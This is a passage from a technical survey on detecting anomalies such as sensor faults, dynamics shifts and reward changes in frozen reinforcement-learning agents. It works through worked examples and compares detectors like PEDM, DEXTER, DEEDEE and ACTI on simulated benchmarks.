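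The delay becomes detectable again when the vehicle changes speed. If it slows to half a metre per second, a transition detector predicts 5 centimetres a step, but the late readings keep advancing by 10 for another five steps. After that, the readings also advance by 5 and the evidence disappears. If the vehicle changes speed once every 100 steps, only 5% of steps carry any evidence. Even if a detector picked out those steps perfectly, it would be at chance on the rest, and its AUROC per step would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best of eight detectors reached 0.697 on delayed observations.

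Mittag and colleagues created that delay by editing the recorded observations after each flight, so the policy had acted on up-to-date readings. A vehicle whose camera was actually delayed would also act late. It might brake too close to a shelf or weave along its route, and a state detector could detect this.

If a constant offset makes the position sensor read 50 centimetres too far to the right, the first faulty step looks like a jump, but every later movement has the right length and direction. A transition model that predicts movements therefore provides no further evidence of the fault, at least until the vehicle brushes against something. A state detector may still provide plenty of evidence if the readings show the vehicle driving through a shelf.

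### Movements that look normal and outcomes that nobody checks

A transition detector can miss the back aisle that was absent from training. If the floor there is the same as everywhere else and the model predicts how far the vehicle moves, its errors will be as small as usual. An occupancy detector fills this gap because it scores how unusual the place and the action are, whatever happens next. Mittag and colleagues included one for this reason, but adding its score to their transition detector brought no clear benefit on the anomalies they tested. In practice, a transition model may also make large errors in a new aisle because it never learned that region, which would raise an alarm by accident.

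Disagreement detectors have a different limitation. As Mittag and colleagues point out, they never compare the models' predictions with the observed next state. Suppose three models predict that the vehicle will move 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres, and it moves 10 centimetres on dry floor but 15 on oil. The variance of the predictions is 0.0067 in both cases, whereas a transition detector would find that even the nearest prediction is 4.9 centimetres off on oil. The disagreement score rises only if the slide takes the vehicle to a speed or position that the models saw little of in training, where their predictions are more likely to differ.

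A detector that checks outcomes can still miss a change, depending on how it scores them. At the crossing, a good model of normal operation gives a stop a probability of 8%. If PEDM draws 100 candidate outcomes from such a model, the chance that none is a stop is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. PEDM's score is the distance to the nearest candidate, so it will be close to zero whether the vehicle stops or gets across. The share of stops can then rise from 8% to 56% with hardly any effect on the score. A detector that scores outcomes by their improbability, −ln p, gives 0.08 when the vehicle gets across and 2.53 when it stops, so the same change raises its average score from 0.28 to 1.45.

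A detector may be able to spot a novel entity on sight or only on contact. If the plastic pallets look different in the camera, a state detector can respond before the vehicle reaches them. If the record contains only each pallet's position and weight, and the wheeled pallets weigh the same as wooden ones, the first evidence comes when the vehicle nudges one. A nudged wooden pallet rolls 5% of the time, and a wheeled one, with its brake in an unknown position, rolls 41% of the time. A detector that raises an alarm at every roll therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 41% after a single nudge.

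A detector can do better by recording whether each pallet rolled at earlier nudges. If wooden pallets roll independently at each nudge, one rolls twice in a row only 0.25% of the time. For wheeled pallets the chance is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 36%, because a brake that was off at the first nudge is still off at the second. The total variation distance between wooden and wheeled pallets is 0.36 with either one nudge or two, but waiting for the second roll before raising an alarm removes 19 out of 20 false alarms and loses few correct ones.

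### A drifting sensor or a steady wind

Some pairs of anomalies are easy to detect and impossible to distinguish. Suppose the warehouse also has a drone that counts stock in the yard, and consider its movement along one line. Let x_t be its true position, a_t the movement the policy commands, and w_t and v_t random noise in the movement and in the position sensor. If a steady wind pushes the drone by c at each step, then

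x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + c + w_t and o_t = x_t + v_t

If there is no wind but the sensor drifts by c at each step, then

x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t and o_t = x_t + ct + v_t

In the second case, let y_t = x_t + ct, which is where the drifting sensor places the drone before noise. Substituting gives

y_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t + c(t + 1) = y_t + a_t + c + w_t and o_t = y_t + v_t

These are the wind equations with y in place of x, and they have the same starting point because y₀ = x₀. The policy chooses its actions based on the observations, so it responds the same way in both cases. Every sequence of observations and actions therefore has the same probability under the drift as under the wind.

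A transition detector can notice either wind or sensor drift, because both make o_{t+1} − o_t − a_t average c instead of zero. But the total variation distance between the wind record and the drift record is zero, so no detector that reads only the record can tell which occurred. The derivation assumes open space and a wind that is the same everywhere. If the drone hits a fence that its sensor places a metre away, the collision is evidence of drift.

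The difference matters to the drone's owner. Suppose c is 1 centimetre and the drone is trying to hover over one spot. In the wind, the policy corrects for the push and the drone stays roughly in place. With the drifting sensor, the policy makes the same corrections though nothing is pushing the drone, and after 100 steps the drone is a metre out of place.

Engineers who study fault detection in machinery have long used this distinction. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) lists wind turbulence on an aircraft among the unmeasured disturbances, which it treats separately from faults, and describes finding out which fault occurred as significantly harder than detecting one. For the drone, if the wind is normal operation and the drift is the anomaly, the distance between them in the bound is zero, so a detector tuned to ignore steady winds will also ignore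 sensor drifts of the same size.

The source of a disturbance may matter less if the only aim is to keep a machine on target. *Achieving State Estimation Equivalence for Misassigned Disturbances in Offset-Free Model Predictive Control* (Rajamani, Rawlings and Qin, 2009) showed that a controller can perform equally well whether it models a lasting disturbance as entering through the machine's inputs or its outputs, provided the engineers set the noise estimates appropriately. Someone deciding whether to replace a sensor still needs to know the source.

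A second sensor, such as a camera on the warehouse roof that also measures the drone's position, would solve the drone's problem. In the wind, the two measurements would agree apart from noise, but with the drift they would separate by 1 centimetre a step. The number of sensors an engineer needs depends on the faults, as *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) shows for a battery cell. One sensor could not detect every fault. Some pairs of sensors detected them all but could not tell them apart. A third sensor made an internal short circuit identifiable, but an external short circuit and a faulty load-current sensor still looked alike.

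Varying the actions can sometimes distinguish faults that would otherwise require another sensor. A motor that delivers 80% of its command loses 2 centimetres a step when the command is 10, which produces the same measurements as a sensor that drifts backwards by 2 centimetres a step. If the command drops to 5, the motor loses only 1 centimetre but the sensor still drifts by 2. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) therefore defines diagnosability for a particular sequence of controls over a window of N steps, as the smallest average separation between the measurements expected under the true fault and those expected under any other candidate. For the motor and the drifting sensor, this separation is zero at constant speed and positive once the speed varies. For the wind and the drifting sensor, it stays zero at any speed.

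*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes detectability, a fault's distance from normal operation, from identifiability, its distance from another fault. Both are distances between distributions of the true state, so they describe a drone whose position is known. Applied to the observation–action record, the same definitions would make wind and drift detectable but not identifiable.

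Learning a separate model of each component doesn't remove the ambiguity. AdaRL learns such models, but Huang and colleagues don't call the result the true model because the data do not determine it in general. *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a fast detector for agents, suggests that many types of anomaly affect trajectories in related ways, so a simple detector may cover several at once. This similarity makes anomalies easier to detect but their causes harder to identify.

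### Adding up weak evidence

Many anomalies are too small to notice in one step. Suppose a detector's score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the anomaly raises its mean by σ/2. The AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous score exceeds a random non-anomalous one. The difference between the two scores has mean σ/2 and standard deviation √2 σ, so the AUROC is Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

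If the detector adds up 20 scores, the shift grows to 20 × 0.5σ = 10σ, while independent noise grows only to √20 σ ≈ 4.47σ. The shift is then 2.24 standard deviations, and the AUROC is Φ(2.24/√2) ≈ 0.94. At ten decisions a second, this takes two seconds. A shift half as large would need 80 steps for the same AUROC. This follows a general rule, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites for detecting machine-written text: if one sample gives a total variation distance of δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples.

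The samples have to be at least nearly independent. If each score instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, as it might when a slow gust or a badly lit aisle affects many steps in a row, the noise in a sum of 20 scores grows to about 14.9σ and the AUROC is only 0.68. Summing over 20 steps then helps very little, because they contain little more information than one.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds scores without a fixed window. Its total starts at zero, and at each step it becomes

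g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the new score, ν is its normal mean and k is a small allowance. In normal operation the total tends to fall back to zero. With k = σ/4, a shift of σ/2 makes it climb by σ/4 a step on average. By a standard approximation for independent scores, a threshold of 4σ gives an alarm after about 13 steps and a false alarm about every 77. Doubling the threshold to 8σ lengthens the delay to about 29 steps and makes false alarms almost ten times rarer, at one in roughly 740 steps. For the vehicle, that is still more than one every two minutes.

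A sequential test cannot detect an anomaly from a score whose distribution hasn't changed. For example, if a frozen policy ignores rewards, even a million steps of observations and actions give no evidence that the reward has changed. But a sequence can contain evidence even when each step looks normal alone. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about faults whose state distributions overlap at any one instant but whose whole trajectories are distinguishable, and the delayed camera is another example.

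### Types of anomaly against families of detectors

In the table below, "can see" means the score can respond as soon as the changed part of the process takes effect. "Indirectly" means the score responds only to consequences of the change, such as the agent ending up somewhere unusual. "Cannot see" means the score's distribution stays the same. The entries assume a frozen policy that does not read rewards, and a change that affects situations the agent meets.

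Actuator faults belong in the dynamics column when the log contains only the commanded actions, as it did in Mittag and colleagues' tests. If the vehicle also logs what its motors did, comparing that with the commands reveals the fault directly. A sequential test has the same entry as the score it adds up.

| Family | Observation corruption | Dynamics shift | Reward change | Novel entity | Other-agent change |
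|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Can see, if single readings become unusual; a delay leaves them normal | Indirectly, once the agent reaches unusual situations | Cannot see | Can see, if the observation shows an unfamiliar property | Indirectly, if the new behaviour creates unusual scenes |
| Temporal-feature | Can see, if the pattern within the window changes | Can see, if the motion within the window changes | Cannot see | Can see, if the object looks or moves unusually within the window | Can see, if the others' movements appear in the observations |
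| Transition | Can see, if readings stop following from commands; a constant offset shows only at the start | Can see, if the prediction error grows | Cannot see | Can see, once the object behaves unlike familiar ones | Can see, if the score reflects how often each outcome occurs |
| Disagreement | Can see, if the faulty readings are unfamiliar inputs | Indirectly, once the agent reaches unfamiliar situations | Cannot see | Can see, if the object makes the input unfamiliar | Indirectly, if the new behaviour creates unfamiliar inputs |
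| Policy uncertainty | Can see, if the faulty reading makes the actions harder to rank | Indirectly, if the agent reaches situations where it has no clear choice | Cannot see | Can see, if the object makes the actions harder to rank | Indirectly, if the new behaviour creates such situations |
| Occupancy | Can see, if the pairing of reading and action becomes unusual | Indirectly, once the agent reaches unusual situations | Cannot see | Can see, if the observation shows an unfamiliar property | Indirectly, if the new behaviour creates unusual situations |
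| Reward monitor | Indirectly, if the agent's mistakes cost it reward | Indirectly, if the new outcomes earn different rewards | Can see, if rewards are still available after deployment | Indirectly, if the object affects what the agent earns | Indirectly, if the others' behaviour affects what the agent earns |
| Other-agent model | Indirectly, if the fault distorts the others' recorded moves | Indirectly, if the others react to the new conditions | Cannot see, unless the others react to the new rule | Indirectly, if the others behave differently around the object | Can see, if the record includes their moves and what they were responding to |

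## Experiments with faulty sensors and altered dynamics

To grade a detector, researchers need to know the exact step at which an anomaly began, so nearly all experiments with faulty sensors and altered dynamics take place in simulation. The experimenter trains a policy, freezes it, lets it run normally for a while, and then introduces a sensor fault or changes the dynamics.

### Four sensor faults and four changes in dynamics

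*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) reports an early set of tests on seven simulated machines, from a cart that balances a pole to a four-legged robot with 28 readings. For each machine, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal runs, then 1,000 runs with each anomaly, which began at a random step and lasted to the end of the run.

Four of the anomalies affected sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and an error that grew slowly. The other four changed the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and altered parts such as a longer pole or a weaker engine. The policy acted on the faulty readings. Danesh and Fern corrupted at most 20% of the readings and avoided anomalies that soon made the machine crash, because a crash is trivial to detect and a detector should raise the alarm before one happens.

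The main detector, RIQN, is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It predicts each reading from all earlier readings, without using actions. Its score is the average gap between 40 sampled predictions and the actual value. The AUROC, averaged over RIQN, a variant of it and two simpler predictors, was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor anomalies, depending on the machine, and 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in dynamics.

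Altered dynamics were harder to detect than sensor anomalies, and they also did more harm. A simulated lunar lander that normally earned a reward of 213.5 earned between 124 and 186 with a sensor anomaly, and between 81 and 118 with altered dynamics. Altered dynamics may be harder to detect because a sensor fault changes the reading at once, while wind adds only a small push at each step. But the anomalies also differed in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of type from the effect of size. For the walking robots, gravity rose by at most 7%, from 9.8 to 10.5, while a miscalibrated sensor on another machine multiplied its reading by ten.

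Slow drift was the hardest sensor fault for RIQN to detect when it predicted one step ahead. Consecutive readings have almost the same error, so the prediction still closely matches the next reading. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved the AUROC on drift, but lowered it on sensors stuck at zero and delayed alarms by about the same number of steps. With a CUSUM alarm added, the detectors raised false alarms on 7% to 20% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern thought this rate would have to fall by orders of magnitude before anyone could use the detectors.

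The observations from all of those machines contain a few dozen numbers at most. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a state detector on Atari games, where each observation is an image. They took the activations in the last hidden layer of the policy network, grouped them by the action the policy chose, and scored each new image by the Mahalanobis distance from its activations to the nearest group. The anomalies were random noise, perturbations designed to mislead the policy, and images from other games. They also tried a robust version that fits only the most tightly clustered part of the reference data. When that data contained anomalous images, the robust version did at least as well as the ordinary one.

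### PEDM, DEXTER and noise that changes its rhythm

Haider and colleagues introduced the transition detector PEDM in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). They tested it by scaling the agent's actions, adding noise or a constant offset to them, changing the mass of the agent's body, or pushing the agent with an outside force, each at a minor and a severe strength. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM beat the other detectors on almost all of these tests and tied with RIQN on Danesh and Fern's tests.

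Nasvytis and colleagues then designed an anomaly that they expected PEDM to miss. They trained each policy with random noise already present, and during a run they changed only how the noise at one step relates to earlier noise. Before the change, every noise value is independent of the others. Afterwards it follows one of two formulas,

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t  or  Y_t = φ Y_{t−2} + ε_t

where ε_t is fresh random noise and φ is close to 1 (0.95 in their illustrations). The overall size of the noise stays the same.

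In the simplest test, the observation consists only of this noise. DEXTER, which reads a window of ten steps, had an AUROC of 0.89 with the first formula and 0.83 with the second, while PEDM had 0.51 and 0.50.

PEDM fails because of its score, which is based on the distance from each value to the nearest prediction. When noise values are independent, the previous one doesn't help to predict the next, so PEDM learns to predict the same spread of values every time. After the change, each value taken alone still has that spread, so its distance to the nearest prediction is distributed as before. With the first formula, neighbouring values now resemble each other, so a different detector reading the same pairs could notice the change. With the second formula, neighbours remain independent and the pairs are distributed exactly as before, so no detector that reads only one transition at a time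 could do better than guess.

The pattern mostly held when Nasvytis and colleagues added the noise to the sensors of three control tasks. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 settings, and PEDM averaged 0.59. In Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, PEDM detected noise that followed the first formula (0.81 to 0.87) but fell to 0.50 or 0.51 with the second. DEXTER also did poorly there, at 0.60 to 0.63.

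Low results in this study are even weaker evidence of detection than they seem, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. No result can therefore fall below 0.5, and a detector gets credit even if its scores drop during the anomaly, when an alarm triggered by high scores would not go off.

On the older tests of changed dynamics, which detector did better depended on the size of the change. Nasvytis and colleagues ran Haider's five anomalies on Reacher and on Cartpole, the pole-balancing cart. DEXTER won nine of the ten minor cases, and PEDM won nine of the ten severe ones. For severe changes on Cartpole, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, and its CUSUM version raised the alarm within three steps. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71, and its alarm took at least 50 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's ten-step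 window, which still contains mostly normal readings just after a sudden change. The window helps with small changes because it collects evidence that is too weak in any single step.

In this study, a high AUROC didn't guarantee a timely alarm. For three of the severe changes in Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.98, but its CUSUM version took more than 190 steps to raise an alarm in episodes of about 200 steps.

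### Two features in place of 794

DEXTER computes 794 features for every reading in every window. *DEEDEE* keeps two. The first is the window's mean. The second is the similarity between the newest value and the nine before it,

k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are constants. Isolation forests then score the two features, as in DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds, against 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

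On the correlated noise from Nasvytis and colleagues, DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 settings, although neither of DEEDEE's features measures correlation. Its developers leave the reason open, but a short calculation suggests that correlation changes both d and the spread of the window's mean. Let the noise have variance v. If the values are independent, each squared difference averages 2v, so d averages 18v. If the noise follows the first formula with φ = 0.95, the squared difference between values k steps apart averages 2v(1 − 0.95^k), so d averages only about 4v. The mean of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32√v if they are independent and 0.92√v with the correlated noise. Correlated noise drifts slowly away from its average and back, so neighbouring values are close together while the window as a whole can be far from that average.

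DEEDEE, like DEXTER, is weak at detecting severe changes in dynamics. On Reacher, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72 for all five of these changes, while PEDM reached 0.95 or more on four of them.

DEEDEE has exactly the same AUROC for the minor and severe versions of four of the five Reacher anomalies. A larger anomaly should normally be easier to detect, so the score may partly reflect something else, such as how much of the run has passed. The results also list DEXTER's AUROC for changed body mass in Reacher as 0.85 and 0.88, but Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher pair is identical to DEXTER's result on a different task in the same table, so it may be a copying error.

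### Nine faults on one lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine faults in a lunar lander flown by one policy. The lander has eight readings: its position and velocity along two axes, its tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. At each step the policy fires the left, main or right engine, or none. Every detector learned from the same 30 normal flights. Each fault had 20 test flights of up to 500 steps, with the fault starting at step 166.

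Five of the faults corrupt observations. For these, Mittag and colleagues flew the lander normally and edited the saved record afterwards. They added random noise, set readings to zero at random (dropout), scrambled the time order of some readings (a broken correlation), shifted all readings and widened their spread (a regime switch), or replaced each reading with one from a few steps earlier (a delay). The other four faults took effect during the flight. Either an engine command stuck, or the lander's movements grew by a constant factor, grew only on steps when the main engine fired, or grew gradually over 200 steps.

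| Fault | Injected | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay of that detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | into the recording | temporal-feature | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | into the recording | temporal-feature | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | into the recording | temporal-feature | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | into the recording | state (density) | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | into the recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
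| Stuck engine command | live | state (density) | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled movements | live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradually scaled movements | live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Movements scaled only with the main engine | live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The first four faults are easy to detect partly because they are so crude. The noise is proportional to how much a reading varies over the whole flight, so at high settings the lander's height can appear to jump by a large part of its descent in a single step. A broken correlation is subtler because each scrambled reading keeps the same values and only their order changes. A detector that checks one reading at one moment can't detect the change, but over a window of time the order makes no physical sense.

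A state detector did best on the stuck engine command, though this fault might seem better suited to a transition detector. The wrong engine soon pushes the lander into positions and speeds that it never reaches on a normal flight, and the density estimate detects these. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this as a diagnosis of the engine, since the estimate only measures how far the lander strayed from normal flight.

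The AUROC of 0.927 for scaled movements applies to a large fault, which made every movement 2.2 times its normal size. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when movements were only 15% larger and 0.826 when they were 60% larger. Any ranking of faults by how hard they are to detect therefore depends on how severe the experimenter made each one.

The last row of the table is low mainly because the benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous, including steps when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the engine fired on a fifth of the steps, a detector that was perfect on those and at chance on the others would have an AUROC of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The fault also changes where the lander goes next, which may help a detector on the steps when the engine is off.

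The authors expected CUSUM to be the best detector for gradual scaling because it adds up small deviations, but its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.495. They also expected the Mahalanobis distance to do well on displaced readings, but it was not the best detector for any fault.

### Comparing runs at the same time step

For every disturbed flight, Mittag and colleagues flew a matching clean flight with the same random seed and no fault. They left out scores from before the fault began, so they compared the score at step 300 of a disturbed flight, for example, with scores from the clean flights after step 166. This was meant to remove any change in the score due only to elapsed flight time.

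Suppose a detector's score rises by one at each step of every flight, so the first four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fault with no effect starts at step 3. If we compare the scores after the fault starts (3 and 4) with those before it (1 and 2), the AUROC is 1.0. If we compare them with the scores at steps 3 and 4 of the same flight without the fault, which are also 3 and 4, the AUROC is 0.5.

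A trend of this kind explains why the detector that measures how fast nearby trajectories drift apart fell from 0.901 to 0.539 against clean twins. When Mittag and colleagues labelled every step after 166 as anomalous in flights with no fault, this detector still scored an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM also benefited from the passage of time, but much less, and its average fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and the DEEDEE paper all compared steps before and after the onset within the same run. Their anomalies began at random steps, but this doesn't separate the effect of the anomaly from the effect of time, because the anomalous steps still come later in every run. Some of their AUROCs are probably too high, and measuring by how much would require matching runs without the anomaly.

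When the fault is live, the disturbed lander flies a different path from its twin, so at step 300 it may still be in the air when its twin has landed. A detector then gets credit for picking up any difference between a flying lander and a landed one. Mittag and colleagues intended this, since the different path is a consequence of the fault, but it makes live faults easier to detect than the change in physics alone would.

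### A good ranking and a late alarm

PEDM ranked best in OOD-RL-Bench but raised its alarms 272 steps late on average, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal flights. If normal scores are interchangeable, a new one exceeds the highest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). With thousands of held-out steps, this threshold is very strict, and a single awkward touchdown can raise it above the scores that most faults produce. The other detectors had looser thresholds, so the differences in delay in the table partly reflect the threshold rules.

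An engineer would probably prefer the temporal-feature detector for scaled movements. Its AUROC was 0.899, slightly below PEDM's 0.927, but it raised an alarm after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for PEDM.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) sets thresholds in a more principled way, combining learned transition models with conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold by rank. With 99 held-out normal scores, a new normal score has a 5% probability of exceeding the fifth highest, whatever the distribution of the scores. However, the standard guarantee assumes that the scores are interchangeable, which isn't true of scores from successive steps of one flight.

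### ACTI: six environments and ten policies each

Results from one policy for one lander give little support for general claims. In a later study, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments: the lander, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, three simulated robots that run or walk (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), and a simplified version of the arcade game Breakout. They trained ten policies from different random seeds in each environment and repeated the whole procedure, including fitting the detectors, for each policy.

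Mittag and colleagues also proposed a detector called ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility). It learns one model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another that predicts the current state from the next state and the action. The raw score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to a step. ACTI then measures how far this difference is from its normal value at that time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The idea comes from the physics of irreversible processes. Some steps are hard to predict even in normal operation, and they hoped that this difficulty would affect both models and cancel out.

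ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 (95% interval 0.953 to 0.963). PEDM averaged 0.917, DEXTER 0.905 and the temporal-feature detector 0.898. ACTI's lead was largest for faint anomalies. At the weakest of five severity levels, its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. ACTI took 1.7 microseconds to score a step, and PEDM took 222.

The backward model, which was the new idea, did not measurably improve detection. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised its alarms 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. They found this only because they gave both versions the same network size, calibration and averaging.

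Most of the gain came from simpler parts of the design. At the middle severity level, averaging over 20 steps instead of one added 0.040 to the AUROC. Comparing each score with the normal value for that time step, instead of one overall normal value, added 0.009 and raised alarms 16 steps earlier. ACTI's total lead over PEDM was 0.041. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, PEDM scores each step by itself, so adding the same averaging to PEDM might close much of the gap, but the study doesn't test this.

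### Four faults out of nine

The 0.958 is an average over the only four faults whose severity Mittag and colleagues could control in all six environments. They checked each of the nine faults in each environment with a measure that involves no detector, such as how far the readings moved from those of the clean twin. A combination failed if a higher setting produced a smaller effect, if they couldn't find five distinct levels, or if the simulation became unstable. Of 54 combinations, 39 passed, but only sensor noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator passed in every environment. They had originally required six such faults, and lowered the minimum to four after seeing this result but before running any detector.

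This procedure stops researchers from choosing severities that favor their own method. But it also leaves delayed sensors and direct changes to the physics out of the headline average. The stuck actuator is the closest case to a dynamics shift.

The other three faults were made by editing a stored recording, so the policy never received the faulty readings. Suppose noise makes the tilt sensor show an upright lander leaning to the left. With a real fault, the policy would fire an engine to correct the lean and the lander would start to tilt, but in the edited recording no engine fires and the lander stays upright.

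This could bias the results in either direction. The recording lacks the strange positions that a misled policy would get the lander into, which makes the fault harder for a state detector to find. It also contains actions that don't fit the readings beside them, because the policy chose them from the correct readings. A detector that uses both readings and actions could pick up this mismatch, which a real fault would not produce in the same way. In Danesh and Fern's tests, where the faulty readings did go to the policy, the four-legged robot's reward fell from about 3,300 to about 2,200 with each of the four sensor faults.

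Reading the agent's actions raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.010. Mittag and colleagues attribute this small gain partly to policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same state. A pilot with one policy and without the same-time comparison had estimated the gain at 0.09. The 0.010 average covers four faults and leaves out one for which actions matter a great deal.

### Delays and altered dynamics, against the theory

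Fifteen combinations passed the check in some environments but not all, including the delays and dynamics shifts missing from the headline results. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors, including a version of ACTI that doesn't take actions as input, on seven of these combinations.

| Fault | Environment | State (Mahalanobis) | Temporal-feature | PEDM | ACTI without actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
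| Delayed observations | Lander | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.733 | 0.517 |
| Delayed observations | Breakout | 0.482 | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.662 |
| Scaled movements | Lander | 0.545 | 0.723 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| Scaled movements | Acrobot | 0.537 | 0.621 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Scaled movements | Breakout | 0.835 | 0.917 | 0.727 | 0.890 |
| Scaling tied to one action | Acrobot | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Scaling tied to one action | Breakout | 0.419 | 0.586 | 0.600 | 0.897 |

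The results for the delayed lander are close to what the theory of detector families predicts. Delayed readings are inconsistent only with the engine commands, so detectors that ignore actions perform at chance. PEDM and the full ACTI both use the commands. The full ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68, about 0.16 higher than without actions.

On Acrobot, the results for scaled movements also match the theory. Individual states still look normal and the state detector is near chance, while the detectors that compare each state with the next score above 0.93. On Breakout, by contrast, the state detector beats PEDM, and the temporal-feature detector beats both. The experimenters could not alter Breakout's physics directly, so they fed the scaled change back through the observations, which may have pushed the observations themselves outside their normal range. This is consistent with the theory,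 since a dynamics shift can lead an agent into unusual states. Choosing a detector therefore requires knowing both the type of anomaly and how far it will push the observations from normal, which differs between environments.

The results for the disagreement detector, which never checks its predictions against what happened, confirm this more clearly. For scaled movements on Acrobot, its AUROC was 0.587, compared with 0.868 for a single network that predicts the next state and checks it against the actual one. For delayed readings on the lander, the figures were 0.518 and 0.688.

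Sequential tests did worse than the theory might suggest. Adding CUSUM to DEXTER barely changed the average AUROC on the four shared faults (from 0.905 to 0.900) and delayed the alarm from 46 steps to 132. The delays are not directly comparable, because the two versions used different thresholds, with CUSUM's set from the highest total in each normal episode. Plain CUSUM on the readings had an average AUROC of 0.740.

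When Mittag and colleagues scrambled the time order of the lander's readings, plain CUSUM fell to 0.390, well below chance. A lander's readings normally stay above or below their average for long stretches, as it descends or leans, and CUSUM's total climbs during those stretches. Scrambling breaks them up, so the total probably stays lower in the faulty recording than in the clean one, and CUSUM rates the faulty recording as more normal.

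## Experiments with changed rewards

When the policy is frozen and only the reward changes, detectors that use only observations and actions miss the change, so experiments with changed rewards need detectors that use rewards. These experiments are much rarer than tests of faulty sensors and altered dynamics, and their results are harder to interpret because the same fall in reward can have very different causes.

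### Three causes of the same lower reward

Suppose the warehouse vehicle normally spends 20 steps off its planned route on a busy trip. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, it earns 100 − 2 = 98, but one morning the same trip earns 96.

The manager may have doubled the penalty to 0.2, which is a change in the reward rule. Or a fault may be making the counter report each off-route step twice, which is a corrupted reward signal. Or boxes may be blocking an aisle, so that the vehicle really does spend 40 steps off its route and the reward fell because something else went wrong.

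A monitor that reads only trip totals gets 96 every time. Two further checks distinguish the causes. One compares the rewards with the vehicle's own position log to find the penalty for each off-route step. The other replays a stored trip, with its original step count, through the scoring program.

| Cause | Trip total | Cost per off-route step | Score of a replayed old trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rule | 96 | 0.2 | 96 |
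| Corrupted signal | 96 | 0.2 | 98 |
| Blocked aisle | 96 | 0.1 | 98 |

The log alone is not enough to tell the new rule from the faulty counter, because both change the reward the vehicle receives for the same step. Even with the replay, a bug inside the scoring program would look like a new rule.

*Bait* (2026) uses a form of this replay on language models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. A defender mixes openly harmful answers with the model's own answers and scores them all with the reward function. If the harmful answers earn higher rewards on average, the function probably rewards harm. The method does not test whether the function has changed, but scoring the same fixed answers every week would reveal a change.

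### Battery use on a small drone

An early experiment with perturbed rewards comes from Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the reward still to come. The reverse version estimates how much reward an agent should have collected by the time it reaches its present state:

G_t = R_t + γ(S_{t−1}) G_{t−1}

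The test case is a simulated drone that moves around a ring of four locations, L1 to L4, with a charger at L4. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and a counterclockwise move 1%. The "reward" R_t is the battery used in one step, and γ is 0 at the charger and 1 elsewhere, so G_t is the battery used since the last charge. The drone moves clockwise only 10% of the time, so at L3, one counterclockwise move from the charger, it has usually used about 1%.

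The detector learns the distribution of battery use at each location. Its score is the probability that normal use would differ from the observed use by more than one percentage point. The drone needs to store only one running number, so the method suits drones with too little memory for a full log.

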